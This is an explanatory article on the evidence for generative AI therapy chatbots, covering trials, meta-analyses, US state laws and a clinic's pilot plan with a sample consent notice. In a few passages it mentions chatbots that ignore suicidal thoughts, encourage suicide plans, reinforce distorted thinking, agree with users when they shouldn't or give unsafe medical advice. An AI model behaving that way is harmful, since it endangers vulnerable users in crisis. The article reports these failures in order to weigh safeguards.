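In human therapy, empathy and recovery are only modestly correlated. A 2018 meta-analysis by Elliott and colleagues combined 82 groups of clients, 6,138 people in all, and found a correlation of 0.28 between a therapist's empathy and the client's outcome. Squaring that correlation gives the share of variation the two have in common, so empathy is associated with about 8% of the variation in clients' outcomes. The rest is associated with other things, such as how ill the client was to begin with.

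Even the 8% may not be an effect of empathy. A client who is already recovering may rate her therapist more highly. Therapists may also find it easier to empathise with people whose problems are milder and who would have recovered with any therapist. In the meta-analysis, ratings of how empathic a therapist seemed predicted outcomes better than tests of whether the therapist had correctly read the client's feelings. This may be because feeling understood helps clients more than the therapist's accuracy does, or because satisfied clients rate everything highly.

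*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports on a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) in which most participants got written feedback about once a week. Those who reported a stronger therapeutic alliance in one phase had slightly fewer symptoms in the next, while symptoms didn't predict later alliance. We would expect this pattern if the relationship helps people recover. But the analysis was exploratory and covered only 86 people, and the researchers say the result wouldn't survive a correction for the number of tests they ran.

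### The Therabot trial

The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot tested Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College had been developing since 2019. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users to talk for four weeks, and for another four they could use it as they wished.

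| Average change in symptom score after eight weeks | Therabot | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | −7.93 | −4.22 |
| Anxiety | −3.18 | −1.11 |
| Eating-disorder concerns | −10.23 | −3.70 |

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 51% reduction in depression symptoms, but that figure covers only the Therabot group. People on the waiting list also improved, by more than half as many points, so the chatbot accounts for at most the difference of 3.71 points. That is still a worthwhile gain on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

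Users rated their alliance with Therabot at about 3.6 out of 5, similar to what clients in other studies reported with human therapists. The trial had no group assigned to a human therapist, so it can't support senior author Nicholas Jacobson's comparison of the results to "gold-standard cognitive therapy".

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of chatbot studies, reports that clinicians supervised all of Therabot's responses, while most other studies reported no human monitoring. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested a supervised chatbot. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health, and the team repeated the warning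 in Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

### What a waiting list can't show

A trial that compares people using a new app with people on a waiting list measures any effect of the conversations together with the effects of reminders, attention from researchers, hope and a daily habit of thinking about one's mood. The result also reflects the fact that people on the waiting list know they are getting nothing.

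Hlynsson and colleagues' trial shows how misleading that can be. It randomly assigned 263 adults to six groups. Four groups took the course with feedback, which came from a human in two groups and from a language model whose drafts a psychologist checked in the other two. In each pair, one group was told the true source of the feedback and the other was misled about it. The fifth group took the same course without feedback, and the sixth was put on a waiting list.

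After nine weeks, people who had done the course scored 13.64 points lower on a 68-point scale of social anxiety than people who had waited, which is a very large effect. But those who got feedback did no better than those who worked through the course alone. If the trial had compared only AI feedback with a waiting list, the AI would have looked like a powerful treatment, when most of the benefit apparently came from nine written modules. (Only 20 of the 44 people in the self-help group completed the final questionnaire, so feedback may have had a modest effect that the trial missed.)

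The comparison between AI and human feedback was inconclusive. The researchers had decided in advance that a gap of less than 3.32 points wouldn't matter. People with AI feedback did 1.15 points worse, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse. Because that interval includes gaps well above 3.32 points, the trial couldn't show that the AI was as good as the humans. Ten of the people giving feedback were students, and only three were licensed psychologists. The trial also stopped early, with 263 participants instead of the planned 480.

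### Trials with tougher comparisons

Several trials from 2026 compared chatbots with a stronger alternative than a waiting list. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) recruited 185 adults for *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* and included 147 in the analysis. For three weeks, 44 of the 147 used a therapy product called ChatMind, 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 only filled in questionnaires.

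On the main depression questionnaire, ChatMind users improved by 2.67 points more than the questionnaire-only group, and ChatGPT users by 2.47 points more. Both differences are smaller than the 3.3 points or so that Kuta and colleagues give as the smallest clinically important difference. The ChatMind result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046), and only because the researchers had planned to test for improvement alone. A test that also allowed for harm would have roughly doubled the *p*-value. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression, and the two chatbots' results did not differ significantly.

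More than a third of the 147 participants dropped out within three weeks, and the paper is inconsistent about how many. According to its text, 92 completed the final survey, but its table of participants implies that only 71 did. Completion rates are also hard to compare between the two groups, because the researchers tracked ChatMind sessions through the app but relied on ChatGPT users to report their own. By these measures, 62% of ChatGPT users completed all nine sessions, against 39% of ChatMind users.

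*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, in which 540 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression received either Limbic Care, an app that teaches CBT through conversation, or the same material as a static workbook. The app group opened their material 2.4 times as often and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but their symptoms improved no more than the workbook group's. The researchers, most of whom worked for the app's maker, had predicted that the app would also improve symptoms more. Greater use is therefore poor evidence of benefit, although companies often report it as such.

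Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, compared a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 with trained student counsellors, and told participants in both groups that they were talking to an AI. In the main analysis, neither reduced anxiety significantly more than no treatment, though with 30 people in each group the trial could reliably detect only large effects. People with a human counsellor reported much more benefit than those with the chatbot, even though they believed the counsellor was an AI. Blind tests of single replies usually favour chatbots, so this result suggests that their advantage may not last through weeks of conversation. A current model might do better than GPT-3.5.

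ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a trial in which distressed university students had lower anxiety after 12 weeks with a conversational AI platform than after face-to-face group therapy. Group members share the therapist's attention, so the AI's advantage may not hold against individual therapy.

In pooled trials, chatbots have a small effect on depression and little or none on anxiety. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative chatbots. Chatbot users scored an average of 0.21 standard deviations better on depression than comparison groups, so a random chatbot user would be less depressed than a random person from the comparison group in about 56 of 100 pairs. Under a more cautious statistical method, the effect on depression was not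 clearly different from zero. The effect on anxiety wasn't significant, and 14 of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found that CBT chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations and anxiety hardly at all.

Few of the trials followed people for longer than three months. One of the longer trials gave new and expectant mothers access to a generative chatbot and found no reduction in anxiety or depression over a year, according to Yesil's *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (2026).

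A chatbot is probably somewhat better than nothing for mild or moderate depression over a few weeks. Nobody has shown that it is better than a good workbook, or as good as a qualified therapist.

### What the law allows

US states have reacted to this uncertainty in different ways. Illinois passed the strictest of the well-known laws, Public Act 104-0054, in August 2025. It allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy and prohibits them from letting AI conduct therapeutic communication with clients. Rhode Island and Vermont also require a licensed professional. Nevada's AB 406 and a Tennessee law target companies that present an AI system as a mental-health professional. Nevada also bans systems specifically programmed to do a therapist's work. Utah's HB 452 permits mental-health chatbots under certain conditions.

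| | Illinois | Nevada | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a company offer the public a therapy chatbot? | No | No, if it is built to do a professional's work | Yes, if it discloses that it is AI |
| May a therapist have it treat her clients directly? | No | No | Yes |
| May a therapist use AI for notes? | Yes, with written consent if it records or transcribes the session | Yes, if she checks the result | HB 452 doesn't restrict this |
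| Maximum penalty per violation | $10,000 | $15,000 | $2,500 |

Utah requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they aren't human before the first use, after more than seven days without use, and whenever the user asks. The company may not sell what users type or use it to choose advertisements for them. The law covers any chatbot that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy, so a company can't avoid the law by putting a disclaimer under a name like "AI Therapy Chat". A company gets some protection against a charge of unlicensed practice if it files a safety policy with the state and follows it. The policy must require the company to involve licensed professionals in the chatbot's development.

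Another group of laws covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and to publish it. Operators must remind users known to be minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York's similar law requires regular reminders for adults too.

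On October 13, 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 and vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. The vetoed bill would have barred companies from giving children any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm or offering therapy without a professional's supervision. Newsom supported the aim but feared that such broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. His objection has some force, because no developer can promise that a language model will never say a particular kind of thing. A company's only sure way to comply might have been to exclude children.

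The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness. An app that "treats depression" is a device, while one that "helps you manage stress" can usually count as a low-risk wellness product, even if the two hold much the same conversations. A company can therefore avoid this regulation by claiming less for its app, and it then has no obligation to run a trial. The FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health when its advisers met to discuss the technology in November 2025.

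### Restriction and unmet need

Supporters of restriction can point out that we don't let companies sell a drug before showing that it works. A therapy chatbot has small and uncertain benefits, it sometimes fails people in a crisis, and no licensing board can discipline it. It may also keep someone from seeking better help, which wouldn't show up when chatbot users are compared with people on a waiting list.

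The counterargument is that most people who need treatment don't get it. Jacobson puts the US average at 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Kuta and colleagues cite an estimate that only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries, and 8% in poorer ones, receive even minimally adequate treatment. For these people, it is realistic to compare a language model with a waiting list, and a small benefit to each of millions of people would add up to a large one.

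But the need for treatment supports using whatever works at scale, which may not be a chatbot. The workbook matched Limbic Care, and Hlynsson and colleagues' written course worked about as well without feedback. Neither can encourage a suicide plan or leak a conversation. People seem to prefer talking to reading, so a chatbot may reach some who would never open a workbook, but a trial would have to show that they improve.

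Bans on therapy products leave people free to use general-purpose chatbots, which did about as well as the therapy product in Kuta and colleagues' trial but have fewer clinical safeguards. A law that only restricts what products are called could therefore push people towards the less supervised option. Woebot, one of the more thoroughly studied products, closed its app in June 2025, which its founder attributed partly to the cost of meeting FDA requirements. For low-risk support, Utah's approach seems to fit the evidence better, because it protects users of a product that they would otherwise replace with ChatGPT. The case for requiring a licensed professional is much stronger for treating serious illness, where a failure could be fatal.

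### What clinicians can use, and what clients must agree to

A therapist should start by asking which chatbots her clients already use. *Ethical decision-making for large language model use* (Fulmer, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) suggests sorting these uses by risk. If a client reads about anxiety on a chatbot that makes small mistakes, the therapist can discuss this with the client and continue to check on it. If the chatbot reinforces distorted thinking, she should monitor the client more closely and perhaps consult a colleague. If the chatbot has ignored suicidal thoughts, or the client plans to follow its dangerous medical advice, she needs to act promptly. This approach is sensible, though nobody has yet tested whether it improves care.

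Of the ways therapists might use a language model in their own work, writing notes has the lowest risk. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* supports a cautious role for language models in helping with documentation or a preliminary formulation of a case, but not as unsupervised decision-makers. The therapist still has to read every note, because a model might write "client denies drinking" when nobody asked about drinking, and the next clinician would rely on it. The client should know whether the software records the session, which company receives the recording and when the company deletes it. Illinois's definition of consent is a good standard anywhere. It requires the client to agree by a clear act and allows them to withdraw later, and accepting general terms of use is not enough.

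Using a model to supervise therapists needs separate consent from the client. Having a model assess from a transcript whether the therapist followed the treatment manual serves mainly to train or check the therapist, and a client who accepted software for her own notes hasn't agreed to this use.

A therapist may also want a model to draft her messages to clients. The psychologist in Hlynsson and colleagues' trial reviewed every AI draft and changed none. We can't tell from the trial whether the drafts were all good or the psychologist had got used to approving them. A clinic could check for this habit by occasionally inserting a flawed draft and seeing whether the therapist catches it. Clients should know that a model is involved, and the trial provides little reason to hide it. Before treatment, people thought human feedback more credible, but being told that their feedback came from a human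 or an AI had no detectable effect on their symptoms or on the therapeutic alliance. With about 44 people in each group, the trial could have missed a small effect.

Between-session exercises place the greatest demands on clients, because clients talk to the model without a therapist present. Their consent has to cover monitoring, emergencies and data storage as well as the exercises.

### A clinic considers a between-session chatbot

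Suppose a clinic in Utah has 200 clients and wants to offer them a chatbot that takes them through CBT exercises between appointments. In Illinois or Nevada it would have to drop the idea at once. In Utah it can go on to ask:

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Finding that should stop the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Does it help people who are already in therapy? | A randomised trial of this product against the same exercises on paper | Users get worse, or leave therapy more often |
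| Does it challenge false beliefs and recognise a crisis? | The clinic's own long test conversations, on the exact version clients will use | It supports a suicide plan, or claims to be a therapist |
| Who responds to an alert at 3 a.m.? | A staff rota and a timed test | Alerts go unread for longer than clients have been told |
| Who can read or keep the messages? | The supplier's contract and a technical check | The supplier may sell them, or train on them without separate consent |
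| What happens when the model changes? | A contract that requires notice and time to retest | The supplier updates it without warning |
| Can clients refuse? | A paper version and unchanged appointments | The clinic needs the chatbot in order to cut sessions |

The clinic will struggle with the top row because most of the trials excluded people like its clients. Huang and colleagues, McFadyen and colleagues, and Hlynsson and colleagues all excluded people already in psychological treatment. The closest evidence is limited. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation* reports that Limbic Care became part of routine group CBT in Britain's National Health Service, under clinician supervision. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* describes a small pilot of a chatbot alongside group CBT in which nobody reported feeling worse because of it. Kuta and colleagues also cite research showing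 that apps used between sessions can improve ordinary therapy, though that research wasn't specifically about generative chatbots.

The clinic can't fill this gap alone, because it has 200 people and a trial would need roughly 720. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, a trial with two equal groups needs about 16/*d*² people in each, which is roughly 360 for the effect of 0.21 that the meta-analysis found.

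The clinic can, however, estimate the work involved. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot on 125 people for two weeks, with no comparison group. They excluded anyone with recent suicidal thoughts or a serious mental illness, but 8% of users still triggered a safety alert. A clinician reviewed the alerts within two hours, and none required a phone call. At that rate, 200 clients would produce 16 alerts a fortnight, or more than one a day, and these could come at any hour. The clinic's clients are probably also at higher risk than the people in the study. If the rates seen with Therabot are a better guide, staff would have to step in about 28 times over safety and 25 times over bad replies in eight weeks.

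On this evidence, the clinic shouldn't offer the chatbot to everyone, but a small pilot is defensible if none of the stopping findings turns up. The pilot could begin with 30 volunteers, use only exercises that a therapist has already taught, and offer the same exercises on paper. It should exclude anyone with recent suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The client whose sister hasn't answered could use the chatbot to list other explanations for the silence and bring the list to her next session. The teacher who lies awake and drinks in secret shouldn't use the chatbot until her therapist has found out what she can no longer do. If none of the 30 clients had a serious incident, that would be encouraging but wouldn't prove the chatbot safe, because by the 3/*n* rule the true rate could still be as high as one in ten.

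The clinic could give each volunteer a notice like this, changing the details to match what it really does:

> **Using the practice chatbot.** This chatbot is a computer program, not a person or a therapist. You can say no, and you can stop at any time. Your appointments will stay the same, and you can do the exercises on paper instead. The chatbot helps you practise exercises you have learned with your therapist. It can't diagnose you. It makes mistakes, and it may agree with you when it shouldn't. We don't know whether it works better than paper. Some exercises may make you feel worse for a while. Tell your therapist if that happens. **In an emergency, don't use the chatbot. Call 911, or call or text 988.** Our staff check safety alerts from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. Nobody checks them at night. Your therapist and the clinician on duty can read what you type. The company that runs the program keeps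 it for 30 days. Our contract forbids the company to sell it, use it for advertising or train AI with it. A court could order us or the company to hand over what you type. If we think you or someone else is in serious danger, we may contact someone who can help, even without your permission. Please leave out other people's names. ☐ I want to use the chatbot. ☐ I would rather use paper.

A signed consent form is weak evidence that a client understands what she agreed to, since most people sign such forms without reading them. The therapist can instead ask her to explain, in her own words, who will see her messages and what she would do if she felt suicidal at three in the morning. If she says she would tell the chatbot, she isn't ready to use it.
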